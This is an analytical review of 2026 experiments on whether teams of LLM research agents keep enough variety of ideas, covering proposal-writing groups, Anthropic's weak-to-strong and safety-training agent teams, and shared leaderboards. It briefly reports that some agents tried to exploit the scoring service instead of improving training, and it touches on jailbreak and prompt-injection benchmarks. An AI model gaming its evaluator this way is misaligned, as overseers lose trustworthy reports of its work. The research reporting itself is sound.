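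### Agents that stop exploring

An AI agent may commit too early even when it has nobody to imitate. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two peers, one better than the other. Over 30 runs, the agents tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and never reconsider, and often chose the worse one. A standard rule for bandit problems, which favors options whose value is uncertain, kept trying both peers and then mostly used the better one.

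Zollman's simulated researchers abandon a method when the evidence is against it. The AI agents in these experiments seem to need less evidence to do so, so a model of perfectly rational copies may underestimate how quickly real agents would settle on one method.

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) tested whether agents do better when they can see what their peers have found. In each of 100 rounds, ten copies of a model chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. In some groups, an agent could look up one peer's latest choice and payoff before choosing. Each agent worked only for its own reward and had a fixed allowance of text per round, shared between deciding whom to observe and choosing an option.

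Agents running OpenAI's small model GPT-OSS-20B usually gained by copying. In 93% of the cases that allowed a comparison, the copied option was better than the best one the agent had found by itself. But groups whose members could observe each other tried far fewer options and earned 21% less than groups whose members worked alone. This is the public-good problem that Zollman describes.

Two other small models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, earned about the same whether or not they could observe peers. A simple program that used the optimistic rule to choose both its options and which peers to observe did clearly better when it could observe peers than when it couldn't. So the peers' results were useful, but the language models didn't use them well.

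To counter narrow search, Jha and colleagues forced agents to explore. On a random 15% of turns, agents couldn't observe anyone and had to try an option they had neither used nor seen. Groups that could observe peers still did no better than agents working alone, so narrow search can't be the only problem. Another problem is that agents sometimes used up their whole allowance deciding whom to observe. Qwen agents failed to make a choice in 19% of rounds when they could observe peers, compared with 2% when they couldn't.

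In a further experiment, agents wrote instructions for themselves that their peers could copy and revise, which is closer to how research agents share code. By the end, most agents' instructions descended from one or two of the group's first revisions. Depending on the model, the groups learned somewhat faster or more cheaply than agents working alone, but they showed no clear advantage once both had spent the same amount on learning. Agents might explore more if they worked for a common result instead of their own rewards, but this experiment didn't test that.

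### Comparison with simpler searchers

Particle swarm optimization is an older search method in which points called particles move across a map according to a formula. In a standard version, each particle continues partly in its current direction while two random pulls draw it toward the best point it has found and the best point its neighbors have found. For example, if a particle is at 2 on a line, its own best point is at 4 and its neighbors' best is at 10, and each pull is a random multiple, between zero and two, of the distance to that point, then the particle can land anywhere between 2 and 22, ignoring momentum. It will often overshoot 10 and test points beyond it, whereas an agent that copies its best neighbor moves directly to 10.

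*Unraveling the emergence of collective behavior in networks of cognitive agents* (Zomer and De Domenico, 2026) compared swarms of language model agents with swarms of particles. Individual agents made better decisions than particles because they could recognize patterns in earlier results, but as a group they tended to settle too early. The paper attributes this to the agents' tendency to seek consensus and to the same skill at exploiting patterns that helped them individually. If this explanation is right, more capable agents won't necessarily make a better group.

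Changing who communicated with whom reduced the problem, but the agents then usually took longer to converge than the particles did. De Domenico adds in his newsletter, *Complexity Thoughts*, that groups of agents found the best solution more reliably than isolated agents only when their pattern of communication preserved enough variety. Zollman found the same trade-off between reliability and speed in his simulations. This is consistent with the small effect of networks on the hidden map, because all of those networks gave each agent the same amount of contact.

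### Groups that write research proposals

All these games have an exact score. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied a more open-ended task. Small groups of agents discussed a machine learning topic for several rounds, and each group then wrote one research proposal. Most groups consisted of three copies of DeepSeek-V3 with different role instructions. For each arrangement, 50 separate groups worked on each of 20 topics, producing 1,000 proposals.

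The Vendi score estimates how many distinct ideas a set of proposals contains. If the set divides into clusters of identical proposals, and cluster i makes up a share pᵢ of the set, the score is

e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four identical proposals score 1, two identical pairs score 2, and four unrelated proposals score 4. Three identical proposals and one unrelated one score 1.75, which is less than 2 because one of the two ideas dominates. Real proposals are partly similar, so the calculation replaces each idea's share of the proposals with the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between embeddings, divided by the number of proposals. Two proposals with a similarity of 0.8 score 1.38.

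Chen and colleagues compared five types of group. The ratings in the table are out of ten.

| Type of group | Vendi score | Rated novelty | Rated workability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-career researchers, no leader | 8.08 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Senior leader with junior members | 6.93 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixture of senior, mid-career and junior | 6.08 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
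| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The scores are surprisingly low for proposals on 20 topics. Any two machine learning proposals have fairly similar embeddings, so a score of 8 doesn't mean that the groups had only eight ideas. The score is more useful for comparing sets. When five doctoral students judged which of two sets was more varied, the majority picked the one with the higher score 87% of the time.

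Experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, although one would expect theirs to be the most varied. Their proposals on neuroscience repeatedly combined computational modeling, changes in the connections between neurons, and clinical uses. The early-career groups wrote about attention, memory replay, alternatives to the usual way of training neural networks, and other subjects. This difference doesn't depend on embeddings, because it also appears in the words of the titles. The experts used 729 different words in 924 titles, while the early-career groups used 958 in 632.

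A likely explanation is that the experts differed within each group, but every group had much the same mix. If every group has a modeler, a biologist and a clinician, many groups will propose a model of something biological with a clinical use. Anyone who wants several teams of copies to explore different ideas should therefore vary the roles between teams as well as within them.

### Whether leaders narrow the search

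Chen and colleagues attribute much of the loss of variety to authority. In groups with a senior leader, the leader assigned topics in the first round and the others mostly kept to them. Junior members opened with phrases of agreement in about 61% of these sessions and with phrases of disagreement in fewer than 1%. In one neuroscience session, the leader asked for work on brain imaging and on its limits and ethics. Nobody suggested another direction, and the final title recombined the leader's topics.

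The scores only partly support this account. Groups with a leader came second of the five, ahead of groups with no distinct roles. The ranking changes when Chen and colleagues remove differences between topics by calculating the score within each topic and then averaging across topics. On this measure, groups with a leader scored 2.29 and groups of senior researchers without a leader scored 3.09. But another comparison in the paper implies a score of 1.66 for groups with no distinct roles, which would again put them behind groups with a leader.

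Seniority itself doesn't seem to reduce the variety of proposals much. When all the agents spoke as equals, those told to act as senior researchers produced slightly more varied proposals than those told to act as junior ones, with average scores of 3.02 and 2.89.

### Adding more agents

Increasing group size from three agents to seven raised the average score within a topic from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen and colleagues divide the score by the number of agents and report that this ratio fell from 1.03 to 0.47, meaning that each added agent contributed less. The ratio exaggerates this decline, because a group of seven still writes only one proposal and there was no reason to expect its score to rise in proportion to the number of agents. If the score had not changed, the ratio would still have fallen to 0.44.

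The gain of 0.23 is very small for more than twice as many agents, and it may not be real. In another test, groups without a leader scored 3.39 at a temperature of 0.3, 3.09 at 0.7 and 3.45 at 1.0. A higher temperature should increase variety, so the dip at 0.7 is strange. The runs at 0.7 came from an earlier batch, which may have differed in some other way. If so, the gain from larger groups could have a similar cause.

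A laboratory with 21 agents could form seven groups of three or three groups of seven. The seven small groups should cover more ideas, because they write more proposals and large groups' proposals are hardly more varied than small groups'. The large groups might write better proposals, but the comparison of group sizes measured only variety.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that group size can also affect which conclusion copies of a model reach. A test with three agents may therefore not predict what a much larger population would settle on.

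### Writing before talking

In the nominal group technique, a method for running human meetings, everyone writes down their ideas before anyone speaks, so that the first speaker doesn't set the direction for the rest. Chen and colleagues had agents write their first contributions without seeing each other's, and these discussions began with more variety than any others.

The advantage didn't carry over to the final proposals. In a controlled test with DeepSeek-V3 agents acting as senior researchers, proposals within a topic scored 2.67 for variety when the agents wrote first, and 3.13 when they spoke in turn from the beginning and could see everything said so far. Writing first gave less variety on all 20 topics. It made no clear difference for agents acting as doctoral students.

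This result makes more sense if we separate variety within a group from variety between groups. Writing first keeps the three agents in a group from influencing each other's initial ideas. But each agent still starts from the ideas the model produces most often, and so do the agents in the other 49 groups. In an open discussion, a chance remark by the first speaker can lead the whole group to unusual ideas, and that remark will differ from group to group. This would explain why open discussion left the groups less alike, though Chen and colleagues didn't test it.

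Chen and colleagues also divided the agents into random subgroups that changed every round. Agents saw only their own subgroups' discussions, and at the end a leader read the most recent discussions and wrote the proposal. Variety recovered partway through, and in the later rounds the agents criticized each other more than in ordinary discussions. Derex and Boyd found a similar benefit when they divided people into pairs. With OpenAI's o1-mini, however, subgroups seemed to reduce variety, although Chen and colleagues treat that comparison as illustrative because it didn't fully control the agents' roles.

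None of these groups saw another group's work, so the study measures how much separate groups differ when they share a model and a way of talking. It doesn't test what would happen if all 50 groups posted their proposals to a forum and then chose what to work on next.

### Interaction or the model

Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety comes mainly from how the agents interact, not from an inherent weakness of the model. Yet they say that GPT-5.1, which OpenAI trained heavily on human preferences, stayed in the same narrow range under every role and form of discussion they tried. If so, the model would be the main cause in at least one case, and changing the form of discussion wouldn't help there.

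Their measurements don't show GPT-5.1 staying so narrow. All the scores below are averages within a topic for groups of three.

| Models | Roles | Form of discussion | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Experts from different fields | Standard | 1.66 |
| GPT-5.1 | Experts from different fields | Writing first | 2.53 |
| GPT-5.1 | Experts from different fields | In turn, seeing everything | 2.82 |
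| GPT-5.1 | Doctoral students | Standard | 2.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Doctoral students | Standard | 2.75 |
| Three different models | Doctoral students | Standard | 3.40 |

Changing the form of discussion raised GPT-5.1's score by 70%, and changing only the roles raised it by about as much. GPT-5.1 was no narrower than DeepSeek-V3 when its agents had the roles of doctoral students. The evidence that interaction matters is therefore stronger than Chen and colleagues' own remark about GPT-5.1 suggests.

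The choice of model also affects how varied the proposals are. Groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 produced more varied proposals than groups of DeepSeek-V3 alone on 19 of the 20 topics. In a smaller trial on five topics, combining models brought no such gain when the agents played doctoral students, but a large one when they played experts from different fields. With those expert roles in the standard discussion, GPT-5.1 also scored lower than DeepSeek-V3. The size of that gap is uncertain because the paper gives two scores for DeepSeek-V3, 3.09 and 2.20. GPT-5.1's score is 46% lower than the first and 25% lower than the second.

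The evidence indicates that both causes matter, but it doesn't show that interaction is the main one. How much each contributes depends on which models and forms of discussion are compared. The results also don't support a general rule that more communication within a group reduces variety. With both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.1, agents produced more varied proposals when they could see everything from the start than when they wrote first.

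### Whether the varied proposals were better

The proposals from experts in different fields were the most alike, but they received the highest ratings for novelty. DeepSeek-V3 both wrote and rated the proposals, so its ratings may reflect the same blind spots as its writing. Even an excellent judge could overestimate novelty when reading one proposal at a time. A plan to combine brain modeling with clinical treatment may look original until the judge sees dozens of nearly identical ones from other groups. The judges in Asaria and colleagues' population have the same weakness.

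The early-career groups' proposals were the most varied and received the highest ratings for workability, but the lowest for novelty and overall quality. Nobody carried out any of the proposals, so we don't know whether the best ideas in the more varied sets were better than those in the other sets, which would matter most to a laboratory, or whether the varied sets just contained a wider range of ordinary ideas.

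On the hidden map, by contrast, a more varied start led to better results, as measured by unambiguous payoffs. But that game lasted only 15 rounds, and trying a new square took one turn, whereas a research agent may need days to test an idea. By late 2026, the leading models were also considerably more capable than those in any of these experiments. More capable agents might notice that they are all starting in the same place, or they might become better at finding and copying the current leader.

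## What teams of automated researchers have done

Teams of automated researchers carry out their ideas, so experiments with them can show whether variety improves results or only makes proposals more varied. The most direct test of assigned directions so far is Anthropic's experiment of April 2026, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 started with different research directions and another nine started with none.

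### Nine copies and a weak teacher

The copies worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. People may face a similar problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In this task, both models judged which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The weaker model was often wrong, so the copies had to find ways for the strong model to learn from its judgments without repeating its mistakes.

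The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

where the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% scores 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents with different directions reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit methods for scoring as often as they liked, which let them partly fit their methods to the test, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Some agents also tried to exploit the scoring service instead of improving the training, and Wen and colleagues disqualified the attempts they caught.

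The starting directions were deliberately vague. One agent's instructions recommended interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another's recommended giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents then chose their own experiments. Agents on the team without directions soon settled on similar ideas, but according to Anthropic, that team still reached almost three times the researchers' score, or a little below 0.69.

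### Measuring variety in bits

To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families. These included data filtering, ensembles of several models, and self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families that the agents were working on:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents in family i. Suppose six of nine agents are working on self-training, two on ensembles and one on data filtering. The three terms are 0.39, 0.48 and 0.35, so the entropy is 1.22 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives 2.3, which means the team is about as varied as one that divides equally among 2.3 families. The Vendi score for research proposals is the same calculation when any two proposals are either identical or unrelated.

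| How nine agents divide | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of families |
|---|---|---|
| All in one family | 0 | 1 |
| Six, two and one | 1.22 | 2.3 |
| Three, three and three | 1.58 | 3 |
| Each in a different family | 3.17 | 9 |

The team with directions kept its variety. The team without them crowded into a few families, self-training above all, and its entropy fell quickly.

However, there was only one team of each kind. Wen and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the entropy by resampling the agents within a team, but those agents read each other's posts, so the estimate doesn't measure how much a second team would have differed from the first. The difference in scores is large enough that directions probably helped, but much of it could be due to luck.

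Both teams used the same forum and shared their code, so the experiment tests the effect of assigning directions, not of sharing. It shows that a team can share everything and still keep its variety for several days. It doesn't show whether either team would have done better if its members had seen less of each other's work.

### Ideas written in advance

During development, Wen and colleagues also tried giving every agent a detailed idea instead of a vague direction, drawn from a large pool that Claude wrote before the research began. The agents made much less progress. The pool was heavily skewed toward a few directions, again including self-training, and further rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas also sounded sensible but failed, and agents committed to them wasted computing time that they could have redirected after the first bad results.

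During development, Wen and colleagues compared three ways of giving agents access to shared findings. Two made agents search a remote database. The third, which copied every finding into each agent's own sandbox, worked best, apparently because agents could browse and come across results they wouldn't have known to look for. The trials were small and none withheld findings altogether, but they don't support the idea that making results harder to find helps a team.

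Wen and colleagues also argue against choosing ideas by score alone. A search program that sees only scores may abandon a whole direction after one failure. An agent can read the training log, discover that a badly chosen setting caused the failure, and rerun the experiment. Researchers in the bandit model can't do this because they learn only that a trial failed, not why. Agents that investigate their failures should therefore drop fewer good approaches by accident.

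Several directions turned out well even though the researchers had expected them to fail. The technical report describes five quite different methods that scored between 0.62 and 0.93. One trains the student first on the examples the teacher is surest about and then on all of them. Another looks inside the student for a pattern that separates true answers from false ones. A coordinator who assigned agents only to directions that experts believed in would have missed some of these.

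### Success outside the original test

The agents developed their methods on chat data, and the researchers then tried two of the methods on other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

A third trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The method chosen for it had scored 0.78 on the chat data, but in this trial it improved results by only half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the large model's preferences poorly, and the method depends on those preferences. They also think that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

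By August the results at this scale were better. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and in about 60 hours Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap between that version's behavior and perfect scores on a safety audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, closes 72% of the gap. This was a different problem, so the result doesn't show that the April method works at this scale, but it suggests that agents should test their ideas on the model people want to improve.

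### Five copies and a leaderboard

The August experiment is also relevant to how long agents keep to the directions they are assigned. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one type of misbehavior to reduce in a small model. The agents shared results through a forum and a leaderboard, and training with each method took about half an hour.

The teams tried a narrow range of methods. For sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, Anthropic reports that 98% of the proposed methods used one published technique. For power seeking, 95% used one type of training. However, on two of the ten problems, the agents switched to a different type of training once it worked better.

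Chen and colleagues then tested different starting points with 21 teams working on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Seven teams started without a human idea, seven with one human researcher's idea shared by all five agents, and seven with five different ideas, one per agent. The teams with five ideas began with 1.9 bits of entropy across eight families of method, and those with one idea began with 1.5. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of eleven methods belong to the same family. The three groups' scores didn't differ clearly, though the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead on average.

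This seems to contradict the April result, but the instructions were different. Each agent in August received a detailed proposal and permission to drop it if something else clearly did better after a fair trial. It also read the leaderboard and a common survey of the literature before proposing each new method. The April agents had vague directions, so an agent told to use interpretability tools, for example, could abandon one method and still have many others to try in the same direction. Another possible reason is that one family of methods is far better than the rest for jailbreaks, in which case agents lose little by crowding into it.

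The August experiment had seven teams of each kind, so it is the better evidence on how long different starting points keep a team varied. It indicates that different first ideas are not enough to maintain that variety when agents are free to follow the leader. The April experiment is better evidence that variety can improve the result, but it had only two teams.

Chen and colleagues also report that variety was unrelated to performance across the ten problems, because variety stayed roughly level or fell slightly while scores rose. But they plotted the best score so far, which cannot fall and would have risen whether or not variety was helping. A better test would compare more and less varied teams on the same problem, as the jailbreak experiment did.

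Another trial removed the forum and leaderboard from a team working on sycophancy. The team closed 17.1% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 23.3% for a team that had both. Each figure comes from a single run. A run without internet access, but with the literature survey, closed 29.4%, which probably doesn't mean that internet access harms research. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs of one setup vary by more than these differences, so the trial provides very little evidence about the effect of sharing.

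A more forceful way of getting variety had some success. Before an agent could train a model with a new method, a separate AI judge had to rate the method as sufficiently surprising. The best result on sycophancy rose from 23% to 34%, while the best result on power seeking stayed at 41%. But in simulated conversations that the agents hadn't trained for, the new method was much safer than the old one on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The judging requirement clearly led to less familiar methods, but it is uncertain whether they were better.

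### Agents that share results without discussing them

The clearest evidence on communication comes from *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), which removed parts of a team's communication and measured the effect. The system has nine agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, three that propose experiments and six that carry them out. All nine can see the best program so far, a log of results, and lists of dead ends. They also criticize each other's proposals on a forum, form smaller teams around different directions, and reorganize those teams when progress stops.

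One task was to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The score measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better. The original program scored 0.998.

| Arrangement | Best score | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.9777 | 71 |
| One agent | 0.9790 | 50 |
| Results shared, no discussion | 0.9814 | 50 |
| Directions fixed in advance | 0.9833 | 71 |
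| Six agents in isolation | 0.9833 | 50 |

The full system ran more experiments than the agents that couldn't discuss their work, but it had already reached 0.9777 after about 45 experiments, so the extra ones don't explain the difference. Two other runs of the full system ended at 0.9780 and 0.9795, and both beat the run without discussion. Discussion probably helped on this task, but the agents without it also couldn't reorganize their teams, so part of the benefit may have come from being able to move agents to new directions.

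Isolation didn't make the agents' work different at first. Five of the six isolated agents began by finding the same improvement, which was to process half as much text in each training step. Their later improvements differed, but nobody could combine them.

Agents whose directions were fixed in advance did no better than isolated agents, even though they shared and discussed results. When Gao and colleagues instead started with the teams the full system had formed and prevented only later changes, the score was 0.9794, about as good as the full system's worst run. The choice of directions therefore seems to have mattered more than the freedom to change them, although each version had only one run.

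A single agent did better than all the restricted teams. This makes sense if copies that share everything are much like one learner, because restricting their communication then removes information without adding much variety. The team did have an advantage when starting from an already improved program. It accepted seven further changes in 93 experiments, though one was only a new measurement of the starting program. A single agent found none in 100 experiments and never proposed the team's first change.

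Results on three biomedical tasks were less consistent, and they don't support a general conclusion for or against sharing results. Agents that shared results without discussing them did far better than isolated agents at predicting how cells communicate, but worse at two tasks about the properties of drugs. On one of the drug tasks, predicting which drugs interfere with a protein that regulates heartbeat, the isolated agents scored 0.853. The full system scored 0.867 in the main comparison, but its average over three runs was also 0.853.

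Larger teams didn't reliably do better. On the language model task, where lower scores are better, teams of two and nine agents both scored 0.9777, while a team of fourteen scored 0.9821. On a protein task where higher scores are better, a team of two scored 0.874 and a team of fourteen scored 0.506.

### How a shared list of dead ends can mislead

To guard against lucky results, Gao and colleagues' system reruns any new program that appears slightly better than the best so far before accepting it. It rejects a program after a single run if the program appears no better. The failure is then recorded for the whole team, and anyone who wants to try something similar has to explain what is different.

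An unlucky run can end work on a good idea, as it does in Zollman's model. Scores from repeated runs of the same program have a standard deviation of about 0.0007, and several of the improvements the team accepted were worth about 0.0005. If the best program's recorded score is accurate, a change that is truly better by 0.0005 has about a 24% chance of looking no better in its one run. The actual chance is probably higher, because the program with the best score so far has often had a lucky run.

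A simple remedy would be to rerun a sample of near misses, or record how many runs each dead end is based on. An idea that failed once, narrowly, should be easier to revive than one that failed badly five times. Reruns are easy when an experiment takes five minutes, but much harder when it takes a week.

### Working separately or conferring first

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of team on a similar language model task. In the first, three agents proposed and tested changes separately, and a coordinator tried to merge the successful ones. In the second, three agents with different specialties took turns editing one program, read each other's reasons for their edits, and tested the program only after six turns.

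With five minutes of training per experiment, the separate agents made seven improvements in 50 rounds and the specialists made three. But the separate agents kept returning to one setting and shrinking the same part of the model. The specialists changed several parts together, such as the attention pattern and the learning schedule. Their programs also crashed more often, because one agent's edits could conflict with another's.

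The separate agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could test up to four programs per round, including the merged one, while the specialists normally tested one. Seven improvements from as many as 200 tests is not clearly a better rate than three from about 50. Shen and colleagues also judged variety by reading the changes rather than measuring it. Still, their account is consistent with Derex and Boyd's experiment in that separating copies achieves little if they all have the same inclinations.

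The specialists had different roles and also conferred before testing, so we don't know which of these broadened their search. In the groups that wrote research proposals, writing before discussion didn't by itself make the final proposals more varied.

### Two models on one leaderboard

Agents built on different models start with different inclinations, but a shared leaderboard can gradually reduce those differences. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyzed 10,469 experiments that agents using Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran over 27 days. The agents were developing a system to detect collisions in dashcam video, and each saw the 20 best results so far.

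Li used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how differently the two models explored. It compares how often each model tried each combination of design choices, and ranges from 0 if the frequencies were identical to about 0.69 if the models had no combinations in common. The divergence rose to 0.48 when the second model began working in earnest, then gradually fell to about 0.13 as both came to favor the same way of extracting information from the video. These figures are rough because Li couldn't attribute 78% of the experiments to either model.

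This consensus was probably not premature. The agents had tried the alternatives extensively before they agreed, as transient diversity requires, and the approach they favored produced all of the 100 best results. That approach used a model trained on video, while most of its rivals used models trained on still images.

The entropy of the designs, a measure of their variety, dropped from about 2.8 to 0.8 as the agents converged, then rose to 3.8 when instructions in their prompts required them to try something different. A standing instruction may maintain variety better than starting the agents with different ideas, because it applies again each time they converge.

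Using two models from different companies did not protect the project from errors in the code they shared. For much of the project, the code ignored some of the settings the agents chose, so the designs they compared did not differ in the intended way. Another fault led the system to evaluate 8,730 experiments on contaminated data. People eventually found the faults. Both models had relied on the same code for thousands of experiments, so their agreement was not evidence that it worked.

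### When sharing increases variety

In all these projects, agents could succeed by improving on the current leader. Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, gave agents a more open task. Sixteen GPT-4o agents received genetic and clinical data on three types of cancer and were told to discover something new, well supported and important, without being given a specific question.

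The agents differed in expertise and research style, such as a preference for exploring or for working alone. They worked for 40 rounds, writing one report per round. Other agents reviewed each report for its evidence, rigor, importance and originality, and the top half went into a shared archive. Agents could search the archive and invite each other to collaborate.

Liu and colleagues compared this network with the same sixteen agents working without the archive or any collaboration. Almost half of the isolated agents' best findings overlapped substantially, and the researchers had to remove duplicates to get 25 distinct ones. The network's best 25 findings included no duplicates and involved a wider range of genes. An expert in the field also rated them as more novel and of higher quality.

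Sharing findings increased variety in this case, whereas copying the top entry on a leaderboard reduces it. This is probably because the agents were rewarded for originality and could avoid repeating a finding only if they knew about it. Agents can use a shared record to adopt a successful approach or to avoid repeating others' work, depending on their goal.

Part of the difference may come from the reviewing. Reviewers in the network could consult the archive and mark down a repeated finding, but two isolated agents could both get high marks for the same one. The comparison also varied archive access and collaboration together, so it can't separate their effects. Most importantly, nobody tested the findings in a laboratory, so the study shows that the network produced a wider range of credible hypotheses, but not how many are true.

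### What a score can correct

The weak-to-strong agents could discover within hours that an appealing idea didn't work, because they could get it scored. Scores matter even more when the agents are copies of the same model, which may all find the same bad idea convincing. If the scoring doesn't depend on the agents' opinions, it can reveal that an idea is bad even when they all agree on it.

But agents that optimize one score may all end up with methods that work only on that score. Chen and colleagues had one team use a single benchmark to reduce a model's vulnerability to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and on a third it did worse than no training. Three larger teams, each using a different jailbreak benchmark, also found methods whose average effect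 on other benchmarks was close to zero. Trying more varied methods wouldn't have helped much if the agents had kept only those that did well on the one benchmark. Using three to five benchmarks at once produced methods that worked more widely.

Even with several benchmarks, the method at the top of a leaderboard may not be much better than those below it. Chen and colleagues found that in simulated conversations that tested for deception, the winning method did no better than one from the middle of the leaderboard. They checked only four methods on each of two problems, so the result is tentative. If it holds, a team that abandons a middling method for the leader may lose variety and improve only its benchmark scores.

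Mathematics allows a stricter check because a program such as Lean can verify every logical step of a proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The proofs settle a question open since the late 1970s by showing that additions and multiplications alone can't efficiently compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. Both proofs come with Lean versions. Lean would reject an invalid step even if ten thousand copies with the same blind spot agreed that it was valid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant to solve.

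A proof checker rules out false agreement about whether a finished proof is valid, but it doesn't show which unfinished approach is worth continuing. Even in a field where checking prevents premature consensus about results, agents could still reach premature consensus about approaches, for example by all abandoning a promising one because its first steps look unproductive.

### Variety in place of research taste

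Experienced scientists are supposed to have research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has tested them. Wen and colleagues suggest that if taste just means picking directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether automated research needs taste or only diversity. Anthropic proposes that agents could make up for poor taste by testing very many ideas. The bottleneck would then be evaluating ideas rather than generating them.

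The April experiment supports this for problems where results can be scored reliably with little computing. Agents succeeded with ideas that the researchers had expected to fail, and trying a bad idea used only a few hours of computing. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to misbehavior that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and say the conclusions may not apply to open-ended research.

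Suppose 2% of a team's ideas are good, and its test passes every good idea and one bad idea in ten. Out of 100 ideas, two good ones and about ten bad ones pass, so only about one in six of the ideas that pass is good. With 10,000 ideas, 200 good ones and 980 bad ones pass, and the proportion is the same. The larger team has more good ideas, but somebody has to find them among the almost 1,200 that passed. Having more copies of the same AI researcher repeat the test won't remove bad ideas that pass because of an assumption the copies share.

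Choosing among the ideas that pass takes much the same judgment as choosing what to work on. In open-ended inquiry, this judgment also includes deciding whether a question was worth answering, which researchers cannot do just by producing more varied ideas.

People had also used some research taste before the April agents began, in choosing the problem, the scoring metric and the list of directions. When Claude wrote the ideas instead, too many were about self-training.
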